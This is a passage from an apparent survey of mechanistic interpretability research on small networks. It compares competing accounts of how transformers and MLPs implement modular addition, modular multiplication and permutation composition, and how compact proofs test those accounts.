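One remedy is to make the compiled networks more realistic, but then the known answer may no longer be correct. Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting network into fewer dimensions and trained the compressed network to preserve the outputs and the activations at every layer. It sorted almost perfectly, but its activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction). The original network stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed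 network apparently stored it as a single quantity. A probe built for the original encoding could therefore miss the new one, even though the two networks may carry out the same steps.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides networks trained to implement a known circuit, with weights and activations similar to those of ordinary trained networks. More test programs are available too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists a collection of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. People or language models wrote these programs in RASP, so they can't show how a method handles an algorithm that nobody would write in that language.

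### Networks built to be read

Another approach is to change the network to make extraction easier. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discrete Transformer, which stores a list of separate numbers instead of an ordinary residual stream. Each module adds its result to the list as a new number and never changes the old ones. A head copies a number from one position, and each small MLP takes only two numbers as input. During training, each module's choice of what to read starts out soft and gradually hardens, until the module reads from definite places.

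The extraction then uses a very small catalog for attention and none for the MLPs. Software checks whether each head always looks back by a fixed distance or always picks the largest or smallest value within a window. For each MLP, it searches for a formula that fits the inputs and outputs, which is called symbolic regression. In a network that compares the last two bits, two heads both fetched the previous bit, and the whole program simplified to

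yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Some heads fitted neither pattern, but in the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, the rest of the network ignored them.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. Two of the four failures reached 98 and 99 percent accuracy, but a task based on magnetic motion reached only 2 percent. The programs also had small errors on five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. The test sequences usually had ten items. Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rules the formula search could not express. Larger networks gave longer programs with redundant steps. One network's program for adding two numbers had 78 lines, which a penalty on unnecessary outputs cut to 22.

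Making the network readable in this way also limits what it can do. A head that copies from a single position can't average over a whole string as an ordinary head can, and that average is all the three-line program for finding the most frequent character needs. Without it, the Discrete Transformer may need more layers as the input gets longer. Zhang and colleagues had to bring back soft attention to compute a running average.

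The restrictions also influence which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally used an MLP to add the positive part of their difference to one of them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number with attention. In a simulation of a spring, it normally learned the rule

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When the researchers hid the two previous outputs, the Discrete Transformer learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁, which follows from applying the first rule twice. This control helps someone who wants a particular form of the answer, but it also makes a program extracted from a Discrete Transformer weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer solves the same task.

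## Telling similar algorithms apart in modular arithmetic

Like the Discrete Transformer, ordinary networks can solve one task in several ways, and the solutions can be so similar that researchers disagree about whether they differ. The best-studied case is addition modulo p, where sums wrap around at p, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7.

### The Fourier method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network soon memorized these pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data before it could answer the others, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations how the finished network adds:

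1. The embedding turns each number a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, with w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which says how often the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
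3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c).

The network needs no separate step for wrapping around, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequencies 1 and 3 give these scores:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
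| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.62. With both frequencies, the scores are 2 and 0.40, because wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. The second frequency matters even more modulo 113, where the neighbors of the right answer score 0.998 at frequency 1. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

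The trigonometric identities give an exact pattern to look for. Along the direction that the output weights use for the cosine at frequency 14, the MLP's activations were mostly 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb. The two terms have opposite signs and almost the same size, as in the first identity. Ablations, which remove part of a computation to see whether it matters, also supported the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly increased the network's loss (its error measure in training), while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP produces the products in the identities, given that its neurons only add up their inputs and apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

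### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks reliably rediscover known algorithms, as several earlier studies had suggested, and found that they only sometimes do. Some of their networks appeared to use the method found by Nanda and colleagues, which the paper calls Clock. Others, with nearly the same architecture, used a method nobody had described before, which the paper calls Pizza, and many seemed to use neither.

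Clock and Pizza both start with numbers on a circle and end by comparing an angle with each candidate answer. In between, Clock multiplies coordinates and arrives at the point for a + b on the circle. Pizza averages the points for a and b, which takes only addition. The average lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Seen from the center, this point lies at half the angle of a + b or exactly opposite. Doubling the angle gives the right result in both cases. A network can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for c is then

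|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor is what distinguishes Pizza from Clock. It is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the center. Four different pairs add up to 2 modulo 7, and at frequency 1 the right answer gets these scores:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
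| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

A second circle helps here too, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another. At frequency 3, the pair 3 + 6 scores 0.62.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it could only add the embeddings together before the MLP. Two measurements separated them:

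- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how the output responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. In Pizza only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the responses are the same. In Clock, the response to a change in one embedding depends on the other. The measure was 99 percent for constant attention and 33 percent for ordinary attention.
- **Distance irrelevance** shows how much of the variation in the right answer's score has nothing to do with a − b. It is low for Pizza and high for Clock. The constant-attention network had 0.17 and the other 0.85.

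Symmetric gradients rule out Clock but are weak evidence for Pizza. Constant attention adds the embeddings before the MLP acts on them, so the gradients would be symmetric under nearly any procedure. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat distance irrelevance as the decisive evidence for Pizza. When they also reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula explained 75 percent.

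With only one circle, this network got 33 percent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91 percent right. It was running several imperfect copies of Pizza, which were weak at different values of a − b. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

To see what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mixed ordinary attention with constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned Pizza, and the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. In wider networks, this change happened at a higher share. Their explanation is that attention can multiply, which Clock requires, while extra width mainly helps the layers that add. Networks close to the transition had intermediate measurements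 and may run Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

Clock and Pizza both require circular embeddings, which most of the networks lacked. Of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, 34 percent had embeddings that counted as circular. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 10, 12 and 6 percent. The criterion was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used slightly irregular circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms used by those networks for later study. A catalog containing both Clock and Pizza would have had no clear match for about two thirds of the one-layer networks.

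### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does this in networks with constant attention. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, an offset that determines which angles it responds to. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, it computes ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]. It then contributes to the score of each candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, which makes the sum over all neurons close to an integral over φ from −π to π:

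∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c).

The right side is the score the network must compute. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve, with a height that depends on its phase and a width that depends on its weights. Numerical analysts call this quadrature. It is another textbook method, but hardly anyone would have listed it under modular addition.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the integral by 3 to 5 percent. Without trying every input, the researchers could prove only that the error was below limits of 48 to 70 percent. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and it cannot account for the partial cancellation of errors between neighboring regions. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the same main frequency on the input and output sides. The actual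 errors stayed below 10 percent for about four fifths of the frequencies in these 100 networks.

Up to this point, Yip and colleagues add detail to the Pizza account without contradicting it. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is the same kind of quadrature with only two phases, 0 and π/2.

They also found something that makes Pizza harder to recognize. For the outputs of the complete network, the Clock formula fitted better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98 percent of the variance against 86. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

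−cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c).

For the right answer, this term is largest where Pizza is weakest. If it has half the weight of the main term, the score falls from 1 to 0.50 for 1 + 1 and from 0.90 to 0.59 for 5 + 4, but rises from 0.62 to 0.73 for 0 + 2 and from 0.22 to 0.67 for 3 + 6. The scores are then almost as even as in Clock, although the network never multiplied anything before the MLP.

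Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles with doubled frequencies and derived the same term, but considered them unimportant because these circles alone gave only 17 percent accuracy. They compared the two formulas on one circle at a time, which removed the doubled circles and probably explains why Pizza fitted so well. Distance irrelevance can also fail to detect the correction, because it measures the share of the variation that depends on a − b, not the variation's size. A researcher who looked only at how well each formula fits the full outputs would have chosen the wrong algorithm.

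### One template for all solutions

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes that all known solutions follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a class of numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common in that range.

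A prime modulus has no factors to divide by, but a cosine can narrow down the answer in a similar way. It is positive for a run of neighboring numbers on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 3 gives positive scores to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

McCracken and colleagues describe Clock and Pizza at a more abstract level, comparing them to two versions of breadth-first search that use different data structures. They object only to the conclusion that networks with different circuits have nothing in common.

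McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of all others by a tenth of its score. For a modulus of 5,900, eight are enough. The measured number of frequencies grew logarithmically in MLPs and in both kinds of transformer. However, an MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embedding uses every available frequency, about half the modulus. Adding a trained embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and they do not know why. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, though they usually learned other frequencies as well.

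Every cosine is positive on a run of neighbors, so the template will fit any network built from cosine neurons. Its wide coverage is therefore less informative than the growth in the number of frequencies and the preference for exact cosets, which could have turned out otherwise. Unlike the narrower accounts, the template can't be used to predict whether the gradients will be symmetric or which sums a network is most likely to get wrong. A network using Pizza, for example, should have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. A catalog would need both levels, with the template as a heading and the specific procedures below it.

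Several papers from 2026 also describe how the neurons work together. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* treats the computation as a majority vote, in which each neuron gives a biased estimate of the answer and the biases cancel. According to *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, every neuron in a trained two-layer network settles on one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, one for a and one for b. The doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found is the case where the input phases are equal. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that ReLU neurons with random phases that follow this rule add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. These results are consistent with the quadrature account, which also relies on many neurons with well-spread phases.

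### Whether any network uses Clock

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) contradicts an earlier account by arguing that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention learn the same representation, and that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument concerns the inputs to the MLP's neurons, before ReLU. If each neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b with the same phase, all neurons of one frequency together encode only the average of the two points. The possible averages fill a disc, as in Pizza. If the two phases are independent, the neurons encode both points separately, and the possible values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the circle that Clock would require.

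Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance within a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the values formed a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each type. With either kind of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were nearly equal, which indicates similar phases. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

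If this is right, Zhong and colleagues were wrong to say, in their description of Clock, that the angle of a + b exists before the MLP. Nanda and colleagues found the angle in the MLP's activations and attributed it to attention and the MLP together, so their evidence for the Fourier method is largely unaffected.

It is less certain that the two types of network run the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated both earlier measurements on every combination of inputs and candidate answers. The results for the two types overlapped, and neither measurement was enough to classify every network correctly. The two types still differed significantly, and the difference in gradient symmetricity was strong. The overlap could also occur if there are two algorithms and networks with ordinary attention sometimes learn the Pizza algorithm.

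Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a term in a + b before ReLU, so attention does a little of the multiplication that defines Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude in an appendix that neither type of transformer performs vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that both form Pizza's disc. The evidence fits a continuous range better than a single algorithm, with constant-attention networks at the Pizza end and ordinary-attention networks some way toward Clock. Removing the term in a + b from a trained network would show whether the network depends on it.

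### Multiplication in the right coordinates

In modular multiplication, it was hard to recognize the Fourier method at all. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi et al., 2024) analyzed one-layer transformers trained on several operations modulo 97. The embeddings used a few frequencies for addition but all frequencies about equally for multiplication, so the multiplication models seemed to use a different and much less tidy algorithm.

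Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traces this result to the order in which the numbers were listed. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. The exponent is the discrete logarithm of the number:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

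Multiplying two numbers modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 6. For 6 · 5, the logarithms are 3 and 5, which add up to 8, or 2 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 2 is 2, and 30 does leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. A network can therefore multiply with the Fourier method if it places each number on the circle according to its logarithm. The numbers then jump around the circle when listed in the usual order, so a Fourier analysis in that order shows a bit of every frequency.

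Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, using the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues, and analyzed it in both orders:

| Measurement | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the spectrum (Gini coefficient, where 0 means evenly spread) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with more than 85 percent of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

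Nguyen found similarly sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80 percent of training runs modulo 113. The network shown in the table used the frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. Of these, 2, 8 and 56 divide 112, the number of possible logarithms, so they sort the logarithms into exact cosets. Frequency 56 only separates even logarithms from odd ones. This agrees with the preference that McCracken and colleagues observed, but the evidence comes from a single network.

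These measurements describe the network without intervening in it, so they are weaker evidence than the ablations by Nanda and colleagues. Most of them also don't justify the name "Clock", because Pizza networks have sparse spectra and single-frequency neurons too. Nguyen reports neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance. Some neurons did respond to the sum of the two logarithms, as Clock predicts, but for ordinary addition, the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place near Pizza also contain a few neurons that respond to the sum of the inputs.

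Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) had already used this relabeling in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, where they constructed weights for multiplication from discrete logarithms. They also reordered the weights of a trained two-layer network in the same way and found periodic neurons. Nguyen wrongly says they used the usual order. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) also derives the circular arrangement from the logarithm.

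Furuta and colleagues froze the inner layers of a network trained on addition and gave it new embeddings and output weights. This helped it learn multiplication faster, and freezing the inner layers of a network trained on multiplication likewise helped it learn addition. Frozen embeddings did not help in either direction. The researchers suggested that multiplication might need its own representation but share an algorithm with addition, as the discrete logarithm implies.

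A catalog entry for the Fourier method should therefore specify the coordinates in which its frequencies are sparse. These are the numbers themselves for addition and their discrete logarithms for multiplication. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the method to operations in which the order of the inputs matters. Trying out different coordinates risks false matches, because 112 numbers can be ordered in so many ways that some order will make almost any single curve look smooth. The discrete logarithm largely avoids this problem because the task determines it, except for the choice of base. There are 48 possible bases modulo 113, but changing the base only renumbers the frequencies and leaves the spectrum just as sparse.

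## Checking how much of a network an explanation covers

Modular addition is one case of a broader task, multiplying two elements of a finite group. Two research teams trained the same kind of small network on another case, composing permutations of five objects, and disagreed about the algorithm it learned. Both had evidence from weights, activations and ablations. A third team then found structure that both had overlooked, and tested its own explanation by using it to derive a guarantee about the network's accuracy.

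### Permutations, cosets and representations

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third. One element leaves all others unchanged when combined with them, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S5, whose operation is to carry out one permutation after another. The network receives two permutations, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, and it has to output the single permutation with the same effect as the two in sequence.

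A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that leave the object in position 1 where it is form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. Following each of them with a swap of positions 1 and 5 gives the 24 permutations that move this object to position 5, which form a coset of the subgroup. There are five cosets, one for each position where the object can end up, and every permutation in S5 belongs to exactly one.

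A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. In one representation of S5, each permutation becomes a 5 × 5 matrix that reorders a list of five numbers. This representation splits into two parts: lists of five equal numbers, which reordering doesn't change, and lists that add up to zero, which still do after reordering. The lists that add up to zero form a four-dimensional space that doesn't split further, so the representation on this space is irreducible. Mathematicians call it the standard representation.

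S5 has seven irreducible representations, including the trivial one and the sign, which assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. For addition modulo p, the nontrivial irreducible representations are the rotations that the Fourier method uses, one for each frequency.

### The matrix account

Chughtai and colleagues extended the Fourier method to every finite group by replacing the rotations with matrices. Given a representation ρ and two inputs a and b, their algorithm has three steps:

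1. The embeddings convert the inputs into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is for the right answer. For the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same position. In the standard representation, the trace is one less, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2.

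Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of this algorithm, but *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) calls the solution well known. The theorem about traces is standard mathematics, but a programmer would have little reason to multiply two permutations by comparing 120 traces. A list of textbook algorithms would probably not have included this one. A researcher could still find it by generalizing an algorithm already found in a network, as Chughtai and colleagues did.

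Most of the evidence came from one network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the matrix entries of the standard representation and 1 for the sign representation. Of the neurons, 119 corresponded to the standard representation, 7 corresponded to the sign representation, and 2 were never active. The traces for these two representations explained 85 percent of the variance in the output scores.

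Ablations also supported the account. Only 11 percent of the variance in the standard neurons corresponded to ρ(ab), but removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. Removing the parts that corresponded to ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone made no difference.

What this leaves open is the second step. Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how ReLU neurons multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

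### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and examined each neuron's value before the ReLU. Each input's contribution to that value took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. S5 has 156 subgroups, few enough to try them all for every neuron. Stander and colleagues did this for 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on permutations of six objects. For the vast majority of neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total variation. Searching through many subgroups is very unlikely to produce a match that close by chance.

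One of their examples shows how cosets help with multiplication. The neuron tests whether the object in position 1 ends up in position 5. The first permutation moves this object to some intermediate position, and the second brings an object from some intermediate position to position 5. The answer is yes only if the two positions are the same. Each permutation contributes a value that depends on its intermediate position:

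| Intermediate position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first permutation | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution of the second permutation | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If both positions are 2, the contributions cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If the first permutation moves the object to position 2 but the second moves the object in position 4 to position 5, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires. The first object then cannot end up in position 5, and the output weights favor answers that put it elsewhere. If the positions are 4 and 2 instead, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into zero, so this neuron does not detect the mismatch. Stander and colleagues propose that other neurons with different values detect the mismatches this one does not.

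Each of the 25 combinations of a starting and a final position gives one test. Any wrong answer misplaces at least two objects, so at least two of the tests can rule it out, while none rules out the right answer.

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. The traces are the clearest example. If ab and c put three of the five objects in the same positions, they share three of the 25 cosets, and the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix is also 3. Output scores that follow the traces therefore can't show whether the network multiplied matrices or ruled out cosets. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for the sign, where multiplication involves only 1 and −1.

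They also found a pattern that the matrix account does not predict. Neurons that responded to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81 percent. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were different but of the same type, such as those that fix position 1 and those that fix position 2.

The coset account has a different gap. Many sets of values cancel when the intermediate positions match, but some of them would make a poor network, for instance because they also nearly cancel when the positions differ. The account only requires the output weights to be lower inside the coset than outside, and it leaves out the bias, a constant that the network adds to each answer's score. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation, since a pattern that is constant on cosets can mix several.

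### Vectors that a representation permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, examined how each neuron's weights are related. Three matrices describe each neuron, one for each input and one for the output. The researchers guessed, by analogy with a known solution for modular addition, that the output matrix is proportional to the product of the input matrices, and found that the weights matched. They used the earlier result as a source of hypotheses, much as one would use a catalog entry.

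The matrices also had rank one, so each was the outer product of two vectors. Across neurons, some of these vectors formed tight clusters, and the representation's matrices only permuted these clusters. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object being permuted. In a network trained on permutations of four objects, the vectors were the corners of a tetrahedron.

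This account specifies details that the coset account left undetermined. In the example, each of the 25 combinations has one neuron, or several with the same combined weight. They all use the same five values, and each lowers the scores of the answers in its coset by the same amount relative to other answers.

It follows that the network treats all inputs alike. Any wrong answer is what the two permutations would give with some extra permutation p inserted between them. If v(k) is the value in the table's first row for position k, the total penalty for that answer is

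Σ ReLU[v(k) − v(p(k))],

summed over the five positions. If p swaps positions 1 and 2, the penalty is 2, and if it swaps positions 1 and 5, the penalty is 8. For the right answer, p changes nothing and the penalty is zero. The five differences always add up to zero, so for any wrong answer at least one of them is positive and its neuron fires. Negative sums therefore do no harm, provided that all the neurons share the same values.

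The penalty depends only on p. With these values, the right answer leads by exactly 2 for all 14,400 inputs. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. The account also differs from matrix multiplication in that swapping positions 1 and 2 gives the same trace as swapping positions 1 and 5 but a different penalty, which may explain part of the 15 percent of the variance that the traces did not.

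For the weights that connect one input to one neuron, the account is equivalent to the two earlier findings combined. Wu and colleagues prove that weights that belong to a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets must come from a ρ-set. Their account adds an explanation of how the weights within a neuron work together and how the neurons work together.

The account also explains a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues reported. Over 50 training runs, networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign, although both have four dimensions. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the product. A complete circuit has one neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs 25 of the network's 128 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the product. The six-dimensional representation would need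 400, and no network learned it. However, some networks learned a five-dimensional representation that would need 144 neurons, more than the network has, perhaps by using an incomplete set.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a compact proof, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The result is a guarantee that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. Trying all the inputs gives the exact share without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof cheaper. The proof for the group networks has four steps:

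1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. For each input, calculate the margin by which the idealized network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how much of this margin the real network could lose, because its scores differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible loss.

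Suppose the margin is 2. If the real network's margin can be at most 1.5 smaller, the network still gives the right answer. If it could be as much as 3 smaller, the proof doesn't guarantee the right answer for that input, although the network may well give it.

In the second step, bi-equivariance gives the idealized network the same margin for every input, so a single run is enough. The third step compares the two networks' weights without calculating all 120 scores for every input. With m neurons and a group of n elements, the proof takes on the order of mn² operations, compared with mn³ for brute force.

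The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the program that carries out the proof checks the claimed structure and measures its distance from the real weights. A false explanation can only lower the guarantee. Wu and colleagues could therefore extract several explanations from each network and keep the one that gave the best result, which would be cherry-picking in an ordinary comparison of hypotheses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. A complete list of the network's weights, for example, would be perfectly accurate but save no work.

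### The test on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and all of them answered essentially every input correctly. But the proof from the coset account couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any network. The idealized networks preferred the right answers, but the possible loss was always larger than the margin of that preference. Because the coset account doesn't cover biases, the researchers trained separate networks without one for this test, and the guarantee was still zero. They report no separate test of the matrix account, which doesn't specify what the neurons do and so gives no complete idealized network.

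The proof from the ρ-set account guaranteed 50.4 percent on average, but the guarantee was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. These times exclude extracting the explanation from the weights.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that many did not fit the account. In some, the neurons did not all share the same values, so the margin could vary from input to input. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, as if training had got stuck in a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral.

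Of the 100 networks, 55 had neither deviation, and their average guarantee was 91.7 percent. The other 45 must therefore have contributed almost nothing to the overall average. The higher figure seems credible even though the researchers looked for the deviations after the proofs had failed, because both deviations contradict specific claims of the account and anyone can check for them in the weights without running the proof.

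All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier accounts relied on. Their neurons used single irreducible representations, and their weights were constant on cosets. A researcher with either account in a catalog would have found a match in every network, including the 45 that even the more detailed account did not explain. This is a mild case of Olah's warning that a top-down search tends to find support, because both findings were true but neither was enough to explain the networks' answers.

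The account covers other groups less well. The same two deviations affected 48 percent of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78 percent of those trained on the even permutations of five. For the even permutations, wider networks did not noticeably help.

A guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation. To turn the coset account into a proof, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything it leaves open, and they concede that some of these assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. There is no formal rule for turning a verbal explanation into a proof, so another team might get a better guarantee from the same account. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, but only about the quantity it covers. Wu and colleagues got no meaningful result when they tried to limit the loss instead of the accuracy so that the guarantee would also cover the network's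 confidence.

Checking every input is impossible for a language model, so a guarantee that needs less computation would be far more valuable there than for a network with 14,400 possible inputs, but it would also be harder to obtain. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studied only one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers, and even there it identified small, unstructured errors as a major obstacle. A proof has to assume the worst case, in which these errors all add up, even if they mostly cancel in practice. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the method to a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of features. It bounds the error layer by layer, but takes the strength of each feature as given, because including the calculation of those strengths in the proof would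 require too much computation.

### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues had also tested the coset account by altering their trained networks. For example, the account correctly predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would ruin the cancellation, while reversing both would preserve it. It also correctly predicted that absolute values would work better than ReLU, because a neuron would then respond to mismatches in both directions.

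Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one that contains only zero, so the coset account cannot apply. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks for each task:

| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
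| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

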